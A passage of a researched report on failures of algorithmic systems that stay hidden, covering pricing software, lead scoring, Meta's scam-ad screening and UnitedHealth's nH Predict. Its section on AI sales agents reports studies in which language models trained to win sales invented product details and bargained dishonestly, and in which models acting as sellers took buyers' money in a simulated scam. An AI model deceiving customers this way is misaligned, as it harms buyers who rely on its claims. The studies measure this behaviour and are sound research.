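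Because stations that adopt software may differ from those that don't, the researchers used adoption across a station's brand to predict whether the station itself would adopt. Two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov, put the average increase in margins at roughly 15%. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose by almost 40% when every station adopted, compared with markets where none did. (A 2020 draft put these figures at 9% and 28%.) Margins did not rise where only some of the stations adopted, or at stations with no local competitor.

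The last result matters most because it suggests that the gain came from weaker competition. If the software had simply worked out what drivers would pay, stations with no competitor should have gained too, but only stations with competitors did. Where every station in a market had adopted the software, stations also became more likely to respond to a rival's price cut by immediately cutting their own prices, which makes undercutting pointless. This mechanism differs from Hansen and colleagues' because the German software can see rivals' prices.

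Clark and Ershov know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the software firms or petrol brands. In most countries, a firm can legally adopt such software on its own. Nobody has shown that station owners knew the higher margins came from weaker competition, or that they intended this. German stations have to publish their prices, so drivers could see them all but couldn't know what they would have paid without the software.

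### American rents

Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, studied rents from 2005 to 2019 in 50 American metropolitan areas. They relied mostly on conference surveys, press releases and social media to identify which property managers used pricing software. By 2019 about a quarter of the buildings in their data used it.

They tested two explanations for the software's effects. It might help landlords respond faster to the market, in which case users would cut rents sooner than other landlords in a recession. Or it might recommend the rents that are best for all its users together, in which case users would charge more and leave more flats empty.

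They found evidence of both. During the recession of 2008 to 2010, landlords who used the software charged lower rents than comparable landlords and filled more of their flats, so tenants gained. In the recovery of 2014 to 2016, users charged more and filled fewer. They also charged more and had more vacancies in neighbourhoods where many other buildings used the same product. The number of buildings that used a competing product made no significant difference.

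High rents might only reflect high costs, so Calder-Wang and Kim estimated how tenants choose among flats and tested which kind of pricing best explained the rents. A model in which landlords maximise their joint profit fitted better than one in which each maximises its own, but only among landlords using the same software. After the two leading products came under one owner in 2017, the test for coordination between the two products' users was inconclusive.

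The researchers estimate that coordination added an average of $25 a month to the rent of each affected flat in 2019. Across 4.2 million flats, that is about $1.26 billion a year, although the paper gives $1.5 billion. The researchers did not have access to the software, and they use "coordination" to describe a pattern of prices without claiming to have detected an agreement.

### The case for pricing software

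Economists who defend algorithmic pricing can point to the recession results. When demand falls, a landlord who is slow to cut the rent leaves flats empty, while people who would have taken them at a lower rent live somewhere worse. The White House's *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024), though critical, accepts that software that responds to market conditions could make a competitive market more efficient. It estimates only the harm from coordination, not the software's overall effect on rents.

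Personalised prices can also help some customers. Dubé and Misra (2023), in *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare*, ran pricing experiments with a recruitment website and estimated that personalised prices would reduce customers' total gains, but that more than 60% of them would pay less than under the best uniform price.

Some economists also doubt that landlords have much to gain from coordinating. When most buildings are nearly full, a tenant who refuses one landlord's rent can't easily find another flat, so landlords don't compete very hard even without coordination. A landlord acting alone may also sensibly leave a flat empty in the hope of a higher rent later, so high rents and vacancies don't prove coordination.

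Sharing data can change prices without collusion, because each landlord learns more about demand. *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination* (Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to separate the effects of information sharing and collusion in rental data, but its abstract gives no estimate of either. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) warns against treating every price above the competitive level as collusion, since firms can reach high prices without working together to sustain them.

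These are good reasons not to ban the software, but they are less relevant to whether anyone would notice its errors. A landlord whose software correctly cut rents in 2009 could still have been overcharging by mistake in 2015, with healthy revenue in both years.

### RealPage

RealPage, a Texas company, now owns most of the rent-setting software that Calder-Wang and Kim studied. The Roosevelt Institute's *Algorithmic Price Fixing and Housing Justice* draws on investigative reporting to describe how the company's YieldStar product collects data on occupancy, lease renewals and the rents other participating landlords charge, then recommends a rent for each flat. Managers can accept the recommendations or review them, and they reportedly accept 80 to 90% of them.

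Landlords have used products of this kind since the early 2000s, and RealPage announced new customers in press releases. It also published an explanation of how the software uses pooled, anonymised rents to estimate how sensitive demand is to price, but the explanation omits whose demand is meant. Calder-Wang and Kim point out that the software could use the sensitivity that one landlord faces, which is high because tenants can go next door, or the sensitivity that all its users face together, which is lower and leads to higher rents. RealPage presumably knows which one the software uses, but a landlord who follows the recommendations may not.

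ProPublica brought the software to wide attention in October 2022. Tenants sued within weeks, and the US Department of Justice sued in August 2024, alleging an unlawful scheme to reduce competition among landlords. The department quoted a RealPage executive who saw "greater good in everybody succeeding" than in landlords competing with one another.

In the tenants' case, the court applied the "rule of reason", under which tenants would have had to prove that the alleged scheme harmed competition overall. Ordinary price-fixing is automatically illegal, but *Algorithmic Pricing, Rising Rents, and the Future of Antitrust Law* (2026) explains that the court treated this scheme differently because the landlords had joined at different times, had not communicated directly and had not handed all their decisions to the software.

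The main cases against RealPage ended in settlements. The company settled with the Justice Department in November 2025. A federal court has since approved settlements worth nearly $360 million for renters, according to *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026), which cites an October 2026 filing. They cover people who rented between October 2018 and November 2025. The settling companies deny wrongdoing and the court has not decided who is right, according to the official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*. The District of Columbia is still suing RealPage and several landlords. A judge has cancelled the trial date of March 29, 2027, according to Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*.

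### Amazon's Project Nessie

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition and consumer protection agency, made Project Nessie public when it sued Amazon in September 2023. Most of the details were redacted from the first public version of the complaint. The Wall Street Journal reported some of them in October, and the FTC released a fuller version in November.

The FTC alleges that Amazon used an algorithm called Nessie to predict which products other online shops would reprice to match Amazon, raised its own prices on those products, and kept them high if the others followed. It also alleges that Amazon ran Nessie on and off between 2015 and 2019, made more than $1 billion from it, and paused it around Prime Day and the holiday season, when press attention was greatest. If these allegations are true, Amazon knew what the system did and measured how well it worked.

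Amazon describes Nessie as a failure, whereas the FTC describes it as a success at customers' expense. Amazon says that Nessie was meant to stop its automatic price-matching from pushing prices unsustainably low, and that it ran the system for a few years on some products before scrapping it because it did not work as intended.

No court has decided between the two sides. Rhodes (2026), in *Price Fixing*, reports that both filed their last major pretrial answers on November 25, 2026, and that a judge in Seattle is due to begin hearing the case without a jury on March 29, 2027. Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials* reports that the trial date is in dispute. The FTC's headline estimate of more than $11 billion a year in higher prices concerns Amazon's rules for sellers, not the allegation about Nessie.

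### Instacart's price tests

Instacart, an American grocery delivery company, bought the pricing software firm Eversight in 2022. Quartz reports that Instacart began offering retailers price tests on individual items in 2023, limited to ten retail partners. Shoppers who ordered the same item from the same shop at the same time could see different prices. The Associated Press's *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025) reports that the tests were meant to help retailers learn what customers would pay.

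Instacart knew about the tests because it sold them as a service. It had said on its website that shoppers were not aware of them, according to The Packer's *Instacart Ends AI-driven Price Experiments After Criticism*.

Finding the price differences from outside took some organisation. *Same Cart Different Price* (Gardner and Gedye, 2026) describes how Consumer Reports and two campaign groups, Groundwork Collaborative and More Perfect Union, recruited 437 volunteers in September 2025. In five experiments, the volunteers shopped for the same products from the same shop at the same time and took screenshots. Some saw prices up to 23% higher than others. Shopifreaks' *Instacart ends its controversial dynamic price testing program* (2025) reports that nearly three-quarters of the items had more than one price.

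Groundwork Collaborative's *Facing Backlash and FTC Probe, Instacart Ends Pricing Experiments* (2025) puts the possible cost of Instacart's price tests at up to $1,200 a year for a family. That is a campaign group's upper figure, and a random test also gives some customers lower prices. Chain Store Age reports that Instacart said the tests never used personal data, demographics or individual shopping behaviour.

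The groups published their findings on December 9, 2025, and Instacart ended the tests on December 22. The tests had run for just under three years at most. By then the FTC had reportedly opened an investigation. Instacart's $60 million settlement with the agency that month concerned fees and marketing, not the price tests. In October 2026 the FTC ordered nine companies, including Instacart, to explain how they set prices. This is a market study, not a finding that anyone broke the law (James, 2026, *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"*). The companies have 45 days to answer, so the first responses should arrive around mid-December.

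### Errors or practices?

The evidence on these three systems shows failure only where a system's use broke a promise or a law. Otherwise, the systems did what they were meant to do. Landlords bought RealPage's software to earn more, and Instacart's tests were supposed to show people different prices.

The publicly known facts don't show that Instacart's pricing failed, because nobody has shown that a shopper saw a price that the retailer or Instacart did not intend. Instacart has since promised that two families who shop for the same items at the same time, from the same store, will see the same prices, so any difference between them would now be a failure by the company's own standard.

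If the FTC's account of Nessie is right, it was a hidden practice that failed only in the sense that it broke the law. If Amazon's account is right, Nessie was an error that the firm found and ended without telling the public, which would be modest evidence that firms do catch faults in pricing systems.

If the Justice Department's allegations were true, RealPage's software failed by the legal standard, but the settlements did not establish whether they were. The software could also have failed to do what landlords paid for. A landlord might have believed it was recommending the best rent for its own building when it was actually recommending the best rent for all users together. The landlord might never have found out, because its profits would have been higher than if everyone's software had worked as advertised. No public evidence shows whether this happened.

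Only Hansen and colleagues clearly describe a hidden error, using simulations and a proof. The German petrol stations could be a real example if their owners only wanted to react faster to the market, but the owners' intentions are unknown. The evidence that pricing algorithms hide errors from the firms that run them is therefore mostly theoretical.

The hidden practices still provide some evidence of how hard it is for outsiders to detect pricing errors. Instacart's price differences were deliberate and sometimes large, and it took hundreds of coordinated volunteers to document them. A software fault that overcharged the same shoppers would have been no easier for them to see. Instacart might also have found it harder to notice, because a wrong price stands out less when prices are supposed to vary.

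### What a shopper with an individual price can't see

People usually recognise an overcharge by comparing the price with another one. At a supermarket till, a customer can catch a scanner error by checking the receipt against the shelf label. A customer shown an individual price on a phone has no shelf label to check, and other shoppers may see a different price. Yesterday's price is little help if the price changes every day. A rival's price is the best remaining guide, but it will also mislead if the rival's software makes the same mistake.

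The firm has more evidence than a single customer, since it can run a randomized test or compare thousands of customers. When the firm is the buyer, it also has a strong reason to look for errors. Zillow used software to decide how much to pay for houses, and it lost money when it overpaid.

Business customers may be no better placed than shoppers. In August 2026 the FTC and 22 states sued Amazon again, this time alleging that it made billions by manipulating what brands and sellers paid for advertisements on its site (Selyukh, 2026, *The U.S. sues Amazon again*). The allegation concerns a deliberate practice, not a fault.

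New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act took effect in November 2025, after a federal judge rejected a challenge from a retail trade group. With some exceptions, a business that uses an algorithm and a customer's personal data to set an individual price must display the words "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA".

Shoppers learn from the label that other people may be paying a different price, which they might not have guessed, but not which data the firm used, what anyone else paid, or whether the data raised or lowered the price. The label is also the same whether the software worked perfectly or misread a customer's records and added 20%. The law requires it only for prices based on personal data, so Instacart's random tests would not have needed one if the company's description of them is accurate.

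A rule requiring firms to show their standard price beside a shopper's individual price would let the shopper see the difference. But a shopper quoted $12 for coffee that normally costs $9 still would not know whether the retailer meant to charge the extra $3.

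## Lead scoring, ad screening and AI sales agents

If a sales team never calls a good prospect, neither the prospect nor the firm sees any sign of the mistake. A shopper who pays an inflated individual price at least sees the price and can question it.

### What a lead-scoring model can't learn

A lead-scoring model ranks potential customers using facts such as their job and which pages of the firm's website they have read. Salespeople call the highest-ranked leads first and work down the list until they run out of time. The model may give a high rank to someone who doesn't want the product, which wastes a salesperson's call, or rank a good prospect so low that nobody calls.

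A firm soon sees when it has wasted a call, because no sale follows, but it usually never learns that it skipped a good prospect, because it has to call people to find out whether they would buy. Statisticians call this problem selective labels. A label is the known outcome that a model learns from. Banks have the same problem with loans, since they don't find out whether the people they turned down would have repaid.

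Suppose a firm has 1,000 leads. It calls the 200 that the model ranks highest, and 40 of them buy. That 20% success rate looks good, especially if salespeople who picked names at random used to manage 8%. The firm then calls a random 40 of the other 800 leads, and two of them buy. At that 5% rate, the 800 would include 40 buyers. So the 1,000 leads probably included about 80 buyers, and the model found only half of them.

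Two sales are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate among the low-ranked leads runs from about 0.6% to 17%, which means between about 5 and 135 missed buyers. If the firm made 200 random calls and sold to ten people, the range would narrow to about 20 to 70 missed buyers.

Whether the firm should have called everyone depends on what a call costs. If a call costs $10 and a sale earns $500, calling the 800 low-ranked leads would cost $8,000 and bring in $20,000, so the firm misses out on $12,000 by calling only the top 200. If a call costs $30, calling all 800 would lose money, although a better model would have picked out some of the 40 buyers among them.

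Retraining can make the problem worse. If a fault in the data pushes every lead from the building trade to the bottom of the list, nobody calls builders. The next version of the model then has no recent sales to builders to learn from and may keep ranking them last. The success rate on the calls that salespeople do make could stay at 20% throughout.

When a lead-scoring model rejects someone who would have bought, the firm loses the sale but doesn't notice, because the loss is forgone revenue. This counts against the simple form of the claim, since the firm bears the loss rather than its customers. It also poses a problem for the view that whether a failure stays hidden depends only on who bears the loss. A firm can find missed buyers by calling rejected leads at random, much as it can use a holdout to measure a new feature, but somebody has to decide to spend salespeople's time on those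 calls.

Companies that sell scoring software may have little reason to reduce the number of missed buyers. Kumar (2025), in *Pricing AI Model Accuracy*, analyses two firms selling AI models to customers who differ in whether they mind false alarms or misses more. Each firm earns more by reducing the kind of error it already makes less often than its rival. Catching up on the other kind would make the two products more alike and push prices down. Kumar assumes that customers know both error rates, but a firm that buys lead-scoring software can count only its wasted calls, not its missed buyers. A vendor could therefore advertise an excellent success rate per call while its model missed half the market.

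### Wrong facts about customers

A score can only be as good as the data behind it, and some of the data that companies hold about people is badly wrong. In *Data Depot*, Nguyen, Mai and colleagues (2026) examined the records of ten volunteers in four US states who had asked Home Depot, the home improvement retailer, for the personal information it held on them. Six of the ten reports included a guess at the person's occupation. Four of those six people said the guess was completely wrong, and the other two said it was partly wrong.

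The reports also listed a man in a household of four as a woman in a household of seven, and placed a college student with a roommate and no children among "urban-core middle-aged renters with children". One report listed more than 20 extra phone numbers and 12 extra addresses, which the participant confirmed were inaccurate.

The study is too small to give an error rate. Six wrong guesses out of six would be unlikely if most guesses were right, but the volunteers may not resemble other customers. *Data Depot* describes its sample as non-representative and is not meant to measure how common the errors are. It neither alleges nor gives evidence that wrong profiles affected anyone's prices. According to Northeastern University's *Retailers collect data on their customers*, Home Depot said it does not use inferences or socioeconomic data to provide discounts, although it might use them to personalise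 its website and emails.

A wrong profile may usually lead to nothing worse than an irrelevant email. But an email that fails because the profile was wrong looks the same as one that fails because the customer was busy, so Home Depot would have no obvious reason to investigate. Customers don't see the profile unless they request it. They can then ask for corrections, but David Choffnes, one of the researchers, pointed out that a retailer may already have sold the wrong data to someone else.

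Christo Wilson, the Northeastern University computer scientist whom Home Depot's records described as a woman, asked why businesses should pay high prices for questionable data. One possible answer is that poor data can still be profitable. If 1% of all customers respond to an offer and 1.2% of those labelled as parents do, the label may be worth buying even if a third of those labelled have no children. Another possible answer is that, because of selective labels, businesses can't see how many sales they lose by using wrong data.

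### Accurate scores sold to fraudsters

Accurate scores can do more harm than inaccurate ones. Epsilon, a large American marketing company, used data on past purchases to predict who would respond to its clients' mailings. Some clients were fraudsters who told people they had won a large prize, or offered them a personal psychic service, and asked for a fee. People who paid received nothing of value.

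According to the Justice Department's *Marketing Company Agrees to Pay $150 Million for Facilitating Elder Fraud Schemes* (2021), Epsilon admitted that from July 2008 to July 2017, employees in one unit knowingly sold modelled lists of consumers to clients engaged in fraud. The lists covered more than 30 million people, and the schemes disproportionately affected the elderly and other vulnerable people. Epsilon also admitted that the employees kept selling even though they knew that the authorities had arrested or charged these clients or similar ones. The company agreed to pay $150 million, of which $127.5 million was for victims.

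A jury later convicted a former senior executive and a former sales manager. The Justice Department's *Former Senior Executive and Former Sales Manager Convicted of Selling Data* reports evidence that the two used Epsilon's algorithms to predict who was most likely to respond to the frauds. They sold nearly 100 lists to one fraudulent client.

Epsilon's failure was legal rather than technical, and the people who ran the unit knew about it, so the case isn't an example of an undetected error. It does show a weakness in how firms train growth systems. Some of Epsilon's data came from fraudulent clients, and in such data a person who has paid a fraudster looks like a keen customer. A model trained only on purchases can't distinguish satisfied buyers from victims, so it ranks the people a fraud has already harmed as the best leads for that fraud. Distinguishing them requires records of refunds,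 complaints or what buyers actually received.

### How Meta limited its screening of scam advertisements

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, also predicts who will respond to an advertisement. Reuters reported in November 2025, citing Meta's internal documents, that people who click on scam advertisements are likely to see more of them because Meta's software matches advertisements to users' interests. A second system estimates whether an advertiser is committing fraud, and Meta has to decide how sure it needs to be before it acts.

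The Pulitzer Prizes page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints the stories. According to the documents, Meta banned an advertiser only if its systems estimated the chance of fraud at 95% or more. Likely scammers below that level could stay but had to pay more to win an advertising auction. Meta said these "penalty bids" were meant to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that in testing they reduced scam reports and slightly reduced its own revenue.

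A threshold of 95% implies a view about which mistake is worse. Let *p* be the chance that an advertiser is a fraudster, *H* the harm from leaving a fraudster in place, and *C* the cost of banning an honest business. Banning does more good than harm if

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

At *p* = 95%, the two sides are equal when *C* is 19 times *H*. So the threshold makes sense if banning one honest advertiser is as bad as leaving 19 fraudsters in place. It might be, if a ban ruins a small business and most scams take very little money. But the calculation also depends on whose losses the company counts. A fraudster who pays for advertising adds to Meta's revenue, so a company that counted only this year's revenue would never ban anyone. The reasons to ban are fines, lawsuits, damage to the company's reputation, the risk of losing users, and concern for the victims.

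Reuters also found that in the first half of 2025, Meta barred the team that vetted suspicious advertisers from taking actions that would cost the company more than 0.15% of total revenue, or about $135 million. Revenue lost when the team blocked honest advertisements by mistake counted towards the limit too.

A limit like this can determine how sure a firm has to be before it bans anyone. In a hypothetical example, a platform lets its fraud team give up $15 million.

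| Estimated chance of fraud | Revenue from these advertisers | Revenue lost by banning them and everyone above |
|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | $10 million | $10 million |
| 90% to 95% | $5 million | $15 million |
| 80% to 90% | $15 million | $30 million |

The team can ban everyone with an estimated chance of 90% or more before it reaches the limit. If the advertisers in every group then double their spending, the top group alone brings in $20 million. The team has to raise its threshold above 95% and keep advertisers it would have banned before, so the rule becomes more lenient as fraud grows.

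Better software wouldn't solve this, because even a perfect detector could remove only $135 million of fraudulent advertising before reaching the limit. That is about 4% of the $3.5 billion that Meta earns every six months from the legally riskier scam advertisements, according to its documents. Meta could remove more and stay within the limit if honest advertisers bought the empty space.

Meta spokesman Andy Stone disputes this, saying that the 0.15% figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. His account fits another part of the documents, in which Meta estimated that scams, illegal gambling and banned goods had brought in 10.1% of its 2024 revenue and planned to cut that share to 7.3% within the following year. This would be difficult under a strict 0.15% limit unless other advertising replaced most of the lost revenue. Stone also called the 10.1% estimate "rough and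 overly-inclusive" and said that user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% in 18 months. Reuters reported the revenue limit and the 95% threshold separately, so it isn't known whether one was the reason for the other.

Meta's staff had detected the problem and estimated its size, so revenue figures did not hide it from the company. Revenue did influence how much of the problem Meta decided to fix. In the second half of 2024, a special team cut the share of Chinese advertising revenue coming from scams and other banned content from 19% to 9%. Meta then disbanded the team, and the share rose to about 16% by mid-2025. Stone said that the team was always meant to be temporary, and that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide. In May 2025, enforcement staff proposed closing accounts that brought in $2.8 million a month from banned advertisements.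 According to the stories that the Pulitzer Prizes reprinted, the staff first wanted to check that colleagues responsible for advertising growth wouldn't object.

Meta also made scams harder for outsiders to find. Japanese regulators were searching its public library of advertisements to judge how well the company dealt with scams. Meta's staff found the most popular search terms, ran the same searches and deleted the scams that came up. They described the aim as making such content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". Stone replied that this was not misleading, because Meta removed the same advertisements from its platforms. That is true of the advertisements that staff found, but the library would then have made the remaining advertisements look better than they were.

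Victims have had trouble recovering their losses from Meta. Law360's *Meta Beats Investors' Suit Over AI-Powered Facebook Scams* reports that a federal judge in California dismissed a proposed class action over investment schemes advertised on Facebook, because federal securities law barred its state-law claims. MediaPost's *Facebook Users To Court* (2026) reports on an appeal in which users argue that Meta can keep scammers off the platform.

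### Training a model to win sales

As a test, a Reuters reporter placed advertisements on Meta's platforms that promised an improbable 10% weekly return. Meta's AI tools offered to improve them. One suggested version began "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" and promised a steady weekly income from a "proven system". The reporter declined the changes because some of the claims would have broken Reuters' rules against false statements.

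El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether training a language model to win sales makes it more deceptive. They used two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and real descriptions of electronic products from Amazon. For each of 1,024 products, a model wrote two sales pitches. Another language model simulated twenty customers, who each commented on the pitches and chose one. El and Zou then trained the model on the pitch that most customers preferred. In a second version, they also trained it to predict the customers' comments.

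The researchers tested the trained models on 1,024 other products. Another AI model compared each pitch with the product description and flagged any misrepresentation. In one example, the description of a watch case didn't mention its material. The untrained model's pitch didn't either, but a trained model's pitch advertised "soft and flexible silicone material".

| Model | What it learned from | Share of contests won against the untrained model | Misrepresentation before training | Misrepresentation after training |
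|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Choices | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Llama | Choices and comments | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Qwen | Choices | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Qwen | Choices and comments | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |

Misrepresentation rose in all four cases, although El and Zou had instructed the models to stay truthful. The increases were small in absolute terms, between one and five extra misleading pitches per thousand. The abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from two different ways of training Llama. The "increase in sales" is a win rate of 56.3% rather than 50% in contests where the customer had to choose one of two pitches.

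Qwen's misrepresentation rose the most in relative terms, by 57%, while its sales barely improved. This makes it less clear that greater success required more deception. Perhaps customers' choices rewarded confident, specific language, which brought false details with it whether or not they helped sales.

El and Zou also showed people pairs of pitches for the same product and asked which would make them more likely to buy. People chose the trained Llama's pitch in 520 of 925 cases, or 56%. So the gain in appeal extended beyond simulated customers to real people, though nobody in the test spent any money.

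A sales manager who looked only at the win rate would want to use the trained Llama. The firm would find out about the invented silicone later, and only if a customer learned what the case is made of and then returned it or complained.

Training on profit had a similar effect in simulated bargaining. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had language models haggle over cheap goods such as rice and soap. When they trained a small model to maximise its own profit, it got better deals and became less honest. When they trained buyer and seller together, the result favoured sellers, and the two sides gained less in total than before training.

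Even without extra training, the larger models that Miceli-Barone and colleagues tested were misleading about the prices they would accept, but this didn't help them. A seller based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 got only 29% of the available gains, even though it knew the buyer's limit and the buyer didn't know the seller's. However, concealing one's lowest price is an ordinary part of haggling and much less serious than lying about a product.

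A firm might also tell an agent to cheat. *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026) tested ten widely available models as dishonest sellers in a simulated online marketplace. The buyer paid before receiving anything in 61% of 1,200 conversations. In 133 conversations, the model identified the scam in its own reasoning or messages and still took the money. This is evidence of what models will do when instructed, but an employer who gave such instructions would already know about the cheating.

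### Agents that deal with real people

Simulated customers may be too easy to sell to. Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, used 2,790 real conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in a payment. Chen gave a language model the first part of each conversation, asked it to write the customer's next message, and compared that message with the customer's real one.

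The simulation was accurate for people who went on to buy. Among those who didn't, 25% of real messages showed resistance, but only 13.5% of simulated ones did. After a sales pitch, simulated customers considered the offer 75% of the time, compared with 45% for real customers. Telling the model it could be bored or impatient barely reduced the gap between buyers and non-buyers.

A firm that trained its agent on simulated customers could therefore end up with an agent that pushes too hard. The people it drove away would mostly say they were busy and stop replying. The firm would lose revenue without knowing it, as it does when a lead-scoring model misses a buyer. El and Zou's experiment has the same limitation, because their simulated customers couldn't refuse both pitches.

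The largest test of a deployed agent found little sign of deception. In *Selling in the Wild*, Tannenbaum (2026) randomly split 14.8 million visitors to 100 live websites into groups that saw no sales agent, a specially trained agent named Javo, or an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The test ran from May to September 2026, and on 20 of the sites a fourth group could chat with human staff. Javo raised revenue per visitor by 10.0% compared with no agent (95% confidence interval 5.1% to 14.9%), and returns and complaints were no higher.

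Human auditors who didn't know which agent had written each message found claims that the site's own data didn't support in 0.15% of Javo's messages and 0.56% of the GPT-5.2 agent's. A filter checked both agents' prices, discounts and statements about policy before customers saw them. A firm can compare what an agent said with the catalogue, which is a much better safeguard than anything available to a shopper who is offered an individual price.

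Tannenbaum also tried a version of Javo trained without examples of the rules, such as not offering unauthorised discounts. In simulated sales it scored 7.13 out of 10 and the full version scored 7.01, a difference that could be chance. On a separate test of following a shop's policies, it scored 58%, compared with 73% for the full version and 65% for the model before any sales training. This fits El and Zou's finding that training for sales can make a model less reliable. It also suggests that a firm can prevent much of the damage with little loss in sales, if it knows which rules to teach.

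The trial warrants caution because Tannenbaum runs the company that sells Javo, and many of the sites came through Tannenbaum's business contacts. Tannenbaum also reports no independent statistical review or advance registration. Tannenbaum cites an earlier field study by Fang and colleagues, in which a chatbot on a large retail platform raised sales by 16.3% without worsening returns or ratings. However, returns and ratings would not reflect false claims that customers never discovered.

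Anthropic's *Project Deal* describes a one-week marketplace in which Claude models bought and sold belongings for the company's employees. On average, a seller with the stronger model, Opus 4.5, earned $2.68 more for the same item than one with the weaker Haiku 4.5, according to VPN Central's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment*. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* reports that 69 people took part in December 2025, and that those with weaker agents did not realize they were doing worse.

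The experiment falls between simulation and deployment. The people and their belongings were real. The price differences came from runs that mixed the two models, but employees exchanged goods only after a run in which everyone had Opus, so nobody lost money because of a weaker agent. Still, a person who sold a bicycle for $60 would have had no way to know that another agent could have got $63.

A firm can make the same mistake about its own agent. In Tannenbaum's trial, Javo earned 10.0% more per visitor than no agent and 16.9% more than the GPT-5.2 agent. These estimates imply that the GPT-5.2 agent earned the sites about 6% less than having no agent. Tannenbaum had expected a gap of only 1% to 4% between the two agents, which casts some doubt on the figures. But if they are right, a site that gave every visitor the GPT-5.2 agent would have seen plenty of sales in the chat window and no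 sign that it was earning less than it would have without the agent.

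## Cost-cutting systems that hurt outsiders and growth systems that hurt the firm

Most of the pricing cases combined a growth use with losses for customers, so we can't tell from them which of the two helps to hide a failure. To separate them, we need cost-cutting systems whose errors hurt outsiders and growth systems whose errors hurt the firm. If the system's purpose matters more, cost-cutting errors should surface quickly even when they hurt outsiders. If who bears the loss matters more, those errors should stay hidden, and growth errors that cost the firm money should surface quickly.

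### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

About half of the people eligible for Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, have Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run largely with public money. These plans cover care after a hospital stay, such as rehabilitation in a nursing home. The insurer's income doesn't depend on how long a patient stays, so it saves money by paying for fewer days. A patient who still needs care after the insurer stops paying has to pay for it or go without.

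UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, bought a company called naviHealth in 2020 for $2.5 billion. naviHealth had developed nH Predict, software that estimates how much care a patient will need. According to the *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), filed by patients and relatives suing UnitedHealth, the software compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with those of similar people in a database of six million, then predicts a length of stay and a discharge date. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used these predictions to cut off payment regardless of what the patient's own doctors advised.

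The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. Potter (2026) reports in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* that UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and that his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) denies almost all of the allegations. A spokesperson told Healthcare Dive that the company does not use nH Predict to decide coverage and that its decisions follow federal criteria and the terms of each member's plan.

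According to Potter, naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the length the software predicted. The plaintiffs allege that employees who departed from the predictions faced discipline or dismissal, which UnitedHealth also denies. A target like this would undermine the most obvious check on the software, comparing predicted stays with actual ones. If the software predicts 17 days and the insurer stops paying after 17, many patients will leave then, and the prediction will look accurate even if they needed 30 days.

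### What the "90% error rate" measures

The lawsuit is best known for the allegation that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. That figure is the share of challenged denials that are reversed, either through the insurer's own appeals process or by a federal administrative judge. It excludes denials that nobody challenged. The plaintiffs make the allegation "upon information and belief", a legal phrase for something they believe but have not yet proved. UnitedHealth responds that the figure appears to describe the whole market, not just its own plans.

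The plaintiffs also allege that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, but the study they cite covers Affordable Care Act marketplace plans, which mainly serve people too young for Medicare. PBS News Hour gave the same rate when introducing a report by Rogin, and cited federal data on more than 49 million denials in 2021. Potter reports a rate about 60 times higher for Medicare Advantage itself. In 2023, patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of denied requests for advance approval, and more than 80% of those appeals succeeded.

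Suppose insurers deny 1,000 requests, and patients appeal 12% of the denials (120) and win 80% of those appeals (96). The share of denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 9.6%, if the 880 denials that patients didn't appeal were all right, to 97.6%, if they were all wrong. Even the 96 reversals may not all be errors, because some patients win by sending in records that the insurer had not seen.

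People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which would make the unchallenged denials more accurate than the challenged ones. But a sick 90-year-old may give up on a strong case because appeals can have up to five stages.

This is the selective labels problem again. Like a sales team, an insurer could solve it by checking rejected cases at random, in this case by having independent doctors review a sample of denials that nobody appealed. But the insurer has less incentive to check, because the mistakes it finds will mostly be bills it should have paid, whereas a firm that calls rejected leads may gain customers.

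### How the pattern came to light

Each patient could see their own refusal, and their doctor could often say that it was wrong, but neither could see how the insurer treated everyone else. STAT, a health news site, described the use of the algorithm, nH Predict, in March 2023. UnitedHealth says it began using the software in July 2019, about three years and eight months earlier.

*Order* (2026), a ruling on access to evidence by the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-acute claims more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict. Wrongful denials would explain the increase, but so would stricter review of stays that were too long.

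The court has let the plaintiffs sue for breach of contract and of the accompanying duty of good faith. The contract claims depend on whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. In March 2026 the court ordered the company to hand over documents about projected savings on post-acute claims and about the work of its internal AI Review Board.

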